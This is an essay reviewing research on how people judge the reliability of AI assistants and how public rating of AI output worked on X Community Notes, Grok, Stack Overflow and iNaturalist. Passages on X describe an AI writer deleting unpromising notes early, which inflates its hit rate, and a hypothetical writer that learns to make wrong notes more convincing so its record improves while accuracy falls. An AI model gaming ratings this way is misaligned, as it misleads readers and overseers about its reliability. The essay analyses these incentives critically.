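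Splitting the record by topic fixes this if each topic has enough verified answers. Suppose the 100 rare questions cover 20 tools, with five questions on each. Even if the assistant is right only half the time on every tool, it will get at least four of the five questions right on about four tools. Estimating its accuracy on each tool to within about 10 points takes about 100 verified answers per tool, or 2,000 in all. A random sample of users' questions would need 20,000 verified answers to include that many, so it makes more sense to seek out rare questions.

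*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to distrust averages. It compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge that is safe near its supports and sags between them. If two-metre spans alternate with eight-metre ones, the average span is five metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span, weighted by distance walked, is 6.8 metres. A benchmark that gives strong and weak areas equal weight can understate users' risk in the same way. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer ones. In this model, a better assistant makes smaller errors, but they remain just as unevenly distributed.

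### Guessing from one answer to another

A user who has no record of an assistant's answers on her topic has to guess how reliable it will be from its answers on other topics. This works fairly well with people, because someone who can do multivariable calculus has nearly always learned single-variable calculus first. A language model's abilities may not follow that order.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, use the term *human generalization function* for how people infer from a model's past answers what else it can do. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might ask the first model only arithmetic questions but trust the second with all three subjects. If she asks the second model equal numbers of each, it gets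 67% right, while the first, though less capable, answers all her questions correctly.

To study these guesses, the researchers asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Most random pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would. On new pairs, it ranked one that changed people's estimates above one that didn't 81% of the time.

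Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions to score eight models on how well people's beliefs would match the models' actual answers, with 1 as a perfect score. For a user who relies on a model whenever she is more than 50% confident, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who requires 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392. They conclude that large models can make people overconfident when mistakes have serious consequences.

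That gap is small, and because the score adjusts for how often each model is wrong, the gap doesn't mean that GPT-4's users would act on more mistakes. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt the wrong answers. All eight scores imply that people would be a little over 60% confident in those answers. People's confidence in every model's mistakes is stronger evidence of a problem than the ranking of the models.

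### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make many of these guesses by expecting AI to struggle with whatever humans find hard. People would then see success on a hard problem as strong evidence of ability and failure on an easy one as strong evidence of incompetence.

Researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, and the share of people who failed a problem explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results. Other participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems people found hard. For each 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, they lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving it by 3.2 points, about half as much as they did for a human.

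Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, 117 people assigned 60 problems to either a human or an AI and learned whether each choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use humans for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 55% of people ended up with that policy and 34% assigned every problem to the AI. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% ended up with the best policy and 15% assigned it every problem.

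People can also reject a good assistant because of one strange mistake. Parents rated a large majority of answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot, as highly useful. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. One group saw mistakes a person might make, such as misreading which of two related things the user meant, and the other saw odder ones. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second.

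### Whether this still holds for newer models

Human difficulty may predict newer models' mistakes somewhat better. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 339 problems from the Korean university entrance exam. Hundreds of thousands of students had taken these exams, and their error rates showed how hard people found each problem. Those rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy when they answered with little or no reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned at length.

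Those figures are well above 0.2%, but the two studies used different exams. Park and colleagues also averaged over many models, which smooths out their individual quirks. They found that models with nearly the same score could make opposite kinds of mistakes. One failed where students failed, while another solved the hardest problems but missed easy ones. Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% right with extended reasoning, which leaves only about two mistakes to predict.

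*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that language models marking short written answers are not consistently worse on the questions that human markers find hard to agree on.

People still carry impressions of an assistant from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults used a simulated assistant that was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants learned the right answer every time. Those whose opinion of the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion about 3 points higher. Within a task, participants changed their minds about half as much as they should have. If a mistake should have lowered their estimate from 80% to 70%, they typically lowered it to about 75%.

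Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. An assistant's good grammar is probably some evidence about the quality of its travel plans, if only because a capable company built it. But in this experiment the carry-over misled people, and a separate record for each task would have given them a better starting point.

Such a record still depends on how people group questions. Llama 2, one of the models Vafa and colleagues tested, correctly tracked which positions football players had swapped, then failed on an almost identical problem. Both problems would fall under the same topic in any sensible record. The accuracy rate for that topic could be right overall and still not help a user tell the correct answer from the wrong one.

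### One name, several models

A detailed record can also go out of date without anyone noticing. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked four models in September 2025 whether to invest in fictional start-ups whose founders differed in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service used for the test. Only GPT-4.1 remained available under the same dated name. Given identical prompts, it still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about a fifth smaller.

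Facchini couldn't identify the cause. The first test also didn't store the model name that the server returned, so the evidence that it reached GPT-4.1 is the code that sent the requests. Some changes have clearer explanations. From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The notice providers promised for such changes ranged from none to six months.

Other researchers have found changes over shorter periods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour changed between June and August even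 though the researchers had requested a fixed version. One measure of bias halved, a related one stayed the same, and the model began refusing two questions about animals. It used its reasoning mode on 59% of runs in June and on all runs in the closest setup available in August.

These studies show that a rating of "ChatGPT", or even of a named model, may not describe what the next user gets. They measured bias, moral judgement and conduct, so they don't show how fast accuracy changes. A useful rating would have to specify the model version, reasoning setting, available tools, topic and date. Facchini recommends that every response sent to a developer's software include a record of the version that produced it. Chat users would need the same information on screen.

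The more detailed a record is, the fewer verified answers there are behind each figure. With 20 topics, three settings and four versions a year, a year's record has 240 entries, and verifying 100 answers for each would mean checking 24,000. It takes less checking to put a fixed set of questions to the model regularly and start a new record only when the answers change. The set has to test each topic separately. If an update raises accuracy in law from 80% to 85% and lowers it in medicine from 90% to 85%, the average over equal numbers of questions stays the same.

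Some findings still hold when the model changes. Founders from elite universities did better in all 16 of Facchini's test runs, which covered models from five companies. Users may therefore still learn from an old record about a weakness that many models share, even when its figures no longer apply.

### Two users, one question

Two people can get different answers from the same model on the same day, partly because they word their questions differently. Dreyfuss and Raux built their parenting experiment from real pairs of conversations in which users had asked Dewey the same question in different words and received different wrong answers. Earlier messages in a conversation also affect the answer, as Magnus found when he asked ChatGPT about an obscure thesis in philosophy. Stored memory of previous chats may add to the differences, but Facchini's test couldn't measure this because every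 request started without any history.

An AI assistant's answers to the same question can also vary by chance. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that when chatbots scored presidents' actions twice a day with identical prompts, the two sets of scores differed. Scores from consecutive days differed more, though the questions also came in a different order each day. Over 25 days, the scores of Gemini and three Claude setups moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. On any one day, they differed from the other chatbots' scores by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so the choice of chatbot mattered more than the date.

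In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that, on several tasks, the same version of a model changed its answer on a second try in only 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

An average can be accurate even when an assistant's answers vary by chance, but the variation affects whether a list of past mistakes is useful. Suppose one assistant always misses the same tenth of questions, and another has a 10% chance of missing any question. Both average 90% correct. A published list of the first assistant's mistakes would warn the next person who asks one of those questions. A list of the second assistant's mistakes would be useless, but its users could ask again, since a wrong answer would be followed by a right one 90% of the time.

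### Human experts are uneven too

Human experts also have gaps, change over time and contradict themselves, and people still find their records useful. A good heart surgeon may know little about skin, and a lawyer's knowledge goes out of date. But a patient can usually guess where a surgeon's skill ends, because training and job titles roughly match it. Gans accepts that people are imperfect too, but argues that AI is new in how local and hard to predict its errors are. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics test, ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, which none of the human test-takers did. The Korean exam results suggest that newer models differ less from people in this respect.

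Human experts also change more slowly than AI models, and one at a time. A surgeon's skill may decline over years, affecting only her own patients, but a company can replace a model for all its users overnight. People may not allow for this difference. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, a good record increased reliance on AI advisers more than on human ones.

An assistant's one advantage is that testers can question a single version far more often than they could observe any person. Facchini made 5,400 requests to each model in a single run. A surgeon operating five times a week would need over 20 years to build a record that long, but it would still be about the same surgeon, whereas Google and Mistral had withdrawn two of Facchini's four original models within nine months.

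## What happened when AI answers were open to public rating and correction

Since September 2025, some AI systems on X have written Community Notes, which add context to posts that may be misleading. Unlike an assistant in a private chat, each of these systems has a lasting account, and how much it may post depends on the account's public record. Only human volunteers can rate the notes, and everyone can see the ones that win support from people who usually disagree.

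### How X decides which notes to show

Raters mark a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's scoring software then treats each rating as a sum:

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness score. The software infers viewpoints from past ratings. These viewpoints closely match the political left and right, as Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026).

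Suppose 80% of the people rating two notes lean left and the rest lean right. Both sides give the first note 0.8 on average. The left gives the second note 1 and the right gives it 0.2, so its simple average is 0.84 and it would win an ordinary vote. If the two viewpoints are −1 and +1, and all raters are equally generous, the formula estimates that viewpoint raised the left's rating of the second note by 0.4 and lowered the right's by 0.4. Without that effect, the second note scores 0.6 (*μ* + *i*ₙ) and the first scores 0.8.

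A note is marked "helpful" and appears under the post if its score passes a threshold. It is marked "not helpful" if it scores badly, and otherwise it stays undecided. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be shown, and most notes are never marked either way.

### How an AI writer earns its place

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for AI writers. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and built the largest AI writer, so they are reporting on their own system. The scoring code and the ratings are public, so outsiders can check much of what they say.

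A new AI writer first submits practice notes that nobody rates. Software checks the latest 50:

- At least 95% must have links that open.
- At least 98% must be free of harassment and abuse, according to a classifier.
- Enough of them must resemble past helpful notes, according to a model that predicts whether a note addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion.

After that, the writer's quota depends on its hit rate:

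(helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided)

A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 not helpful and 80 undecided has a hit rate of (15 − 5)/100, or 10%, and may post 50 notes a day. At 20%, it may post the maximum of 500. The calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so choosing posts that few people saw doesn't lower a writer's hit rate.

An AI writer needs a hit rate of at least 5% to get more than the smallest of X's four lists of posts to write about. The hit rate is the percentage of notes rated helpful minus the percentage rated not helpful. Most people would not meet this standard. Among human notes with enough ratings to count, 10.4% were rated helpful and 9.0% were rated not helpful, a hit rate of 1.4%.

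By June 2026, 65 AI accounts had begun the entry process. Of these, 32 went on to publish notes and 19 were still active. Of the 33 that never published, only five failed the quality check on content, while 13 never submitted 50 practice notes and 15 passed but published nothing.

SpaceXAI's own writer produced 52% of all helpful notes that month and used 22% of the ratings. Everyone else's notes therefore took nearly four times as many ratings for each helpful one. The writer saves ratings partly by avoiding posts that few people will see and partly by deleting unpromising notes early. Once a note has three ratings, a model estimates its chance of success every 60 seconds and deletes the note if that chance looks low.

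Deleting notes also helps the writer's record. A deleted note still counts in the total, but raters can no longer mark it "not helpful". If the writer in the example had deleted its five bad notes in time, its hit rate would apparently have been 15% instead of 10%. This is a reasonable reward for withdrawing a mistake, but it means the hit rate measures both how well a writer writes and how well it predicts raters.

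### Whether AI notes do better than human ones

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by an American think tank, covers all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of their notes and 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of the AI ones and 68.5% of the human ones were helpful. (The writer with 15 helpful notes and 5 not helpful would score 75% on this second measure, because it ignores the 80 undecided notes.)

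Li and Bakker, both at MIT, ran their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and at first got the opposite result. X showed 13.07% of the AI's 1,614 notes, compared with 18.02% of the 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

The choice of posts probably explains much of the disagreement. AI writers are allowed to write only about posts that users have already flagged, where a note is more likely to be welcome. Human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's study succeeded about twice as often as human notes in general. So the AI writers' lead in R Street's figures may come largely from which posts they write about.

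In Li and Bakker's comparison, the AI writer was at a disadvantage because it had to wait for users to flag a post, while people could write a note immediately. On posts with both human and AI notes, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes.

The number of ratings matters because the software pulls every score towards zero, and pulls harder when there are few ratings. Suppose a note would score 0.45 with unlimited ratings, and the software multiplies this by *n*/(*n* + 5), where *n* is the number of ratings. The note then scores 0.41 with 51 ratings and 0.37 with 22. If the threshold is 0.40, X shows the note only when it has 51 ratings, though the text is the same.

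Li and Bakker adjusted for this in two ways. They first compared individual ratings instead of final verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. They then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a significant difference, but the shares of notes that would have been shown (2.40% and 1.89%) did not differ significantly.

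The AI notes' advantage is small when the same person rates an AI note and a human note on the same post. Raters scored the two notes equally in 71% of these pairs, preferred the AI note in 15.8%, and preferred the human note in 13.2%.

The adjusted results suggest that the AI's text was at least as good as the volunteers'. The raw results show how often its notes reached readers, who don't benefit from a good note if it arrives too late to collect ratings. Li and Bakker don't work for X, but they have published with members of the Community Notes team and were testing an AI writer they had built, so their study is only partly independent.

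### Notes that people help to revise

In February 2026 X added "collaborative notes", which Grok drafts and then revises after volunteers rate the draft and suggest changes. This is much like a user correcting an assistant in a private chat, except that later readers see the revised version.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts. Volunteers' suggestions most often challenged a claim (40%), said whether the post needed a note (21%) or asked for more context (16%). About 5% objected to the use of AI. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgement. Nearly half of all suggestions contained nothing verifiable, so adopting more of them would not necessarily have improved the notes.

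Raters scored the final notes significantly higher than the first drafts. De and colleagues credit the human feedback, and notes improved more when Grok adopted a suggestion that challenged a claim. But the study had no comparison group of notes that Grok revised without suggestions, so some of the improvement may come from giving the model a second try.

Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. (If that figure counts each version separately, about 3% of posts at most got a helpful collaborative note.) The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. Each revision has to collect ratings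 again, so correcting a note can delay when people other than raters see it.

### Whether "helpful" means accurate

Miller and colleagues, Li and Bakker, and De and colleagues all measured what raters thought of the notes, but none had experts check whether the notes were true.

Some evidence suggests that helpful notes are usually accurate. Miller and colleagues cite work by Allen and colleagues, who examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% entirely accurate. But that subject had plenty of good sources, and the notes were written before AI writers joined. In Li and Bakker's study, raters who criticized a note called it incorrect about as often when an AI had written it (24.0%) as when a person had (22.6%). They called AI notes unnecessary more often (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the AI had taken a joke literally.

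The scoring formula protects against notes that please only one political side, but it protects less against mistakes that both sides find plausible. A model trained on ratings may get better at producing such mistakes. SpaceXAI trained one of its note-writing models on what people had previously found helpful, and a second model rejects drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings in ChatGPT showed how training for approval can go wrong.

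Suppose a writer submits 1,000 notes, of which 900 are correct. Raters find 15% of the correct notes and 5% of the wrong ones helpful, so X shows 135 correct notes and 5 wrong ones, and 96% of the displayed notes are accurate. If the writer then learns to make its mistakes more convincing, and raters find 12% of the wrong notes helpful, X shows 147 notes, of which 92% are accurate. The share of notes rated helpful rises from 14.0% to 14.7%, so the writer's record improves even though its displayed notes are less reliable. An occasional expert check of a random sample of displayed notes would reveal the decline.

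A note that X doesn't show may still be accurate. Most undecided notes have too few raters or too little agreement among them. X also never displays a note saying that a post is accurate, however many people find it helpful. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026, and that X showed none of them under the posts.

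### Grok's answers in public

Anyone on X can tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok's answer appears in the thread with no entry test, quota or organised rating.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. About 18% of the requests were for verification and another 37% were for information. Grok usually answered within three minutes. The median answer was displayed 44 times and received no likes, reposts or replies. So most of these answers, though public, had almost no audience to correct them.

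Bobek and colleagues also found that 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, which would leave them little chance to learn how reliable it is. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers had a sample of Grok's replies, not every user's full history. If a sample contains a tenth of all replies, 59% of the users who asked ten times and appear in it would appear only once.

Community Notes rarely appear on posts that people ask Grok about. Wack and Warren's main sample contained 29,294 such posts, and only 3.3% displayed a note when the researchers checked. Among 5,384 replies that people had asked about, only one displayed a note. Grok's own answers are also replies, so they seem unlikely to receive many notes.

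A note on the original post can still contradict Grok. Wack and Warren's figures imply that about 800 posts had both a displayed note and a clear verdict from Grok, and that Grok had called about a fifth of those posts true. Some of those notes objected to how the post framed a claim rather than to the claim itself. But the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, so the person who asked would usually have read Grok's answer first and would have had to return to the post to see the note.

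Grok's accuracy is harder to establish. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied 1.67 million fact-check requests made on X to Grok and Perplexity, another AI service. In their sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through its developer service did better than the bot on X, another case of one name covering different systems.

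A later version of the study, from September 2026, found a smaller gap. Wack and Warren report that it used 188 posts and that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Since the fact-checkers disagreed with each other almost as often, Grok was not necessarily wrong in the other 42% of cases, and a bystander who objects to its verdict will often be no more likely to be right than Grok is.

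In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault and colleagues also report an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. When participants knew the fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their political party, but this did not happen with Perplexity. People's opinion of Grok's name or owner seems to affect how they judge its answers, and that opinion may have little to do with how often Grok is right.

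None of this shows whether people trust Grok less after seeing a stranger correct it. Bobek and colleagues didn't measure trust, and no published experiment appears to have tested the effect of such corrections. A useful experiment would show people the same wrong answer with and without a stranger's correction, then measure whether they rely on Grok's next answer. It would also include wrong corrections of right answers, because otherwise people might learn to believe whoever spoke last.

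### Who does the reviewing

Public correction depends on volunteers, and AI can write answers faster than they can check them. If a person takes 20 minutes to write an answer and a reviewer takes five minutes to check it, an hour of writing produces three answers and 15 minutes of reviewing. If AI cuts the writing to one minute, an hour produces 60 answers, which take five hours to check.

X's quota limits this problem by letting a writer post many notes only if raters like a good share of its notes. In R Street's study, AI notes also took fewer ratings, with 304 for each helpful note compared with 908 for human ones. Miller and colleagues report that the number of helpful notes a day has risen by 86% since AI writers joined.

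But the community may be shrinking. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, found that the number of people writing at least one note a month had fallen by 8.4%. Indicator also describes work by Zhou and Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have developed if X had never added Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, requests, writers, notes and ratings were all significantly below that projection. Other things may have changed on X at the same time. Renault and colleagues saw a similar fall in notes but don't claim that Grok caused it.

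A few AI accounts now write a large share of the notes. In late 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight of them wrote 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues think AI notes add to human work, because 42% of posts with helpful notes have no human note. They infer that volunteers saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. But nobody else may have looked at those posts, or volunteers who are always too late may have stopped trying. The reason matters because people who stop writing notes may also stop rating them.

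### Stack Overflow and iNaturalist

Stack Overflow had used votes, comments and reputation scores for years when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Less than a week later, in December 2022, the site's moderators banned answers written with it. They explained that the answers were too often wrong but looked plausible, and that many people were posting them without the knowledge or willingness to check them. Thousands of answers needed careful reading by someone who knew the subject, and the site's volunteers could not keep up.

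The reputation system failed even though the voters were often competent and programmers can test code by running it. One reason is that it counted each mistake against the person who posted the answer, not the AI that wrote it. Suppose 1,000 people each post three ChatGPT answers, and half of the answers are wrong. ChatGPT has made 1,500 mistakes, but no account has posted more than three. Each poster loses a few points, and the next poster starts with a clean record. X avoids this by requiring an AI writer to use its own account.

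Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated answers was meant to be temporary, but the site kept it, and enforcing it led to a dispute. In 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing most posts on suspicion of AI use, because it thought they were punishing people who had written their own answers. Many moderators went on strike that summer, until the two sides agreed on new rules about evidence. Moderators can't keep a separate record of the AI's answers unless they can reliably tell which ones it wrote.

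People now ask far fewer questions on Stack Overflow. Activity was already declining before ChatGPT, so AI is not the only cause, but many programmers now ask an assistant first. The site's ban on AI-generated answers may have kept the remaining public answers more reliable, but it doesn't apply to the answers programmers now get in private chats.

On iNaturalist, people post photographs of plants and animals, and volunteers identify the species. Image-recognition software suggests names, which users can accept with a click. An observation becomes "research grade" only if at least two people have identified it and more than two-thirds of them agree. One expert can therefore undo a mistake by two beginners, because two out of three is not more than two-thirds. But if both beginners accept the same suggestion and no expert checks it, the software's single guess counts as agreement between two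 people.

In June 2025, iNaturalist announced that it would use a grant from Google's charitable arm to develop generative AI that explains how to tell species apart. Many identifiers objected, and some said they would leave. They worried about mistakes in the explanations, the use of their work to produce them, and AI in general. Their protest suggests that a site can lose expert reviewers before they have reviewed any AI explanations. Because they were reacting to a plan, the protest is not evidence of how accurate the explanations would have been.

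### What differed between the cases

The cases differed in how far they met the conditions for a useful record (a lasting identity, shared feedback and people who act on it):

| Case | Whose record | Who sees the answer | Can raters judge it? | Raters' workload | What a bad answer leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI notes on X | The AI writer's own account | Raters first, then everyone if it passes | Often, with the linked source | Limited by a quota | The writer may post less |
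| Grok's replies on X | Grok's account, with no score | Usually a few people in the thread | Sometimes | No organised reviewing | Usually nothing |
| ChatGPT answers on Stack Overflow | The person who pasted the answer | Everyone | Often, by running the code | More than volunteers could handle | Downvotes, then a ban |
| Species suggestions on iNaturalist | Mostly the person who accepts the suggestion | Everyone | Yes, if an expert looks | Depends on a limited number of experts | Others can outvote it |

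Public visibility alone did little to make AI answers cite sources. Grok's replies and AI notes appear on the same site, but only the notes have to pass a test, and they can't be posted without working links. R Street found at least one link in every AI note it studied. Wack and Warren found that only 30% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches. The link requirement probably explains some of this difference, but it may not explain all of it, because the two kinds of text have different purposes.

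Stack Overflow had competent raters, but too few of them for the number of answers. The quota on X addresses the workload but relies on raters who may know little about the subject. Supporters of public track records would most like experts to regularly judge an identified AI and ordinary users to read the results, but neither case is an example of this.

### Better answers or better-informed users

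Most of the improvement in these cases came from changing what the AI published. Entry tests kept some writers out, quotas limited the weaker ones, and SpaceXAI's writer learned from past ratings and deleted notes that were doing badly. Grok revised its drafts in response to volunteers' suggestions, and Stack Overflow removed AI answers altogether. Readers can benefit from these changes without knowing an AI's record.

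There is much less evidence that public rating changed how much people trust an AI. X labels notes as AI-written on the rating form and on a details page, so someone who only reads the note under a post may not know that an AI wrote it and can't connect its success or failure with a particular writer. The hit rate is mainly useful to X and the people who run the AI writers.

Even a reader who checks the label could draw the wrong conclusion about Grok's answers in a private chat. In June 2026, SpaceXAI's writer drafted notes for about 195,000 posts across X's four main lists, a count that may include some posts more than once. It submitted notes for about 38,000 of them, and raters found notes on about 3,500 helpful. Software and volunteers had filtered out the rest, so X's users saw notes for fewer than 2% of the posts. This is not an error rate, because many of the other drafts may have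 been accurate but unnecessary. But someone who trusts Grok because its notes on X are good is judging it by the few that passed, and its answers in a private chat are first drafts that haven't been through the same screening.
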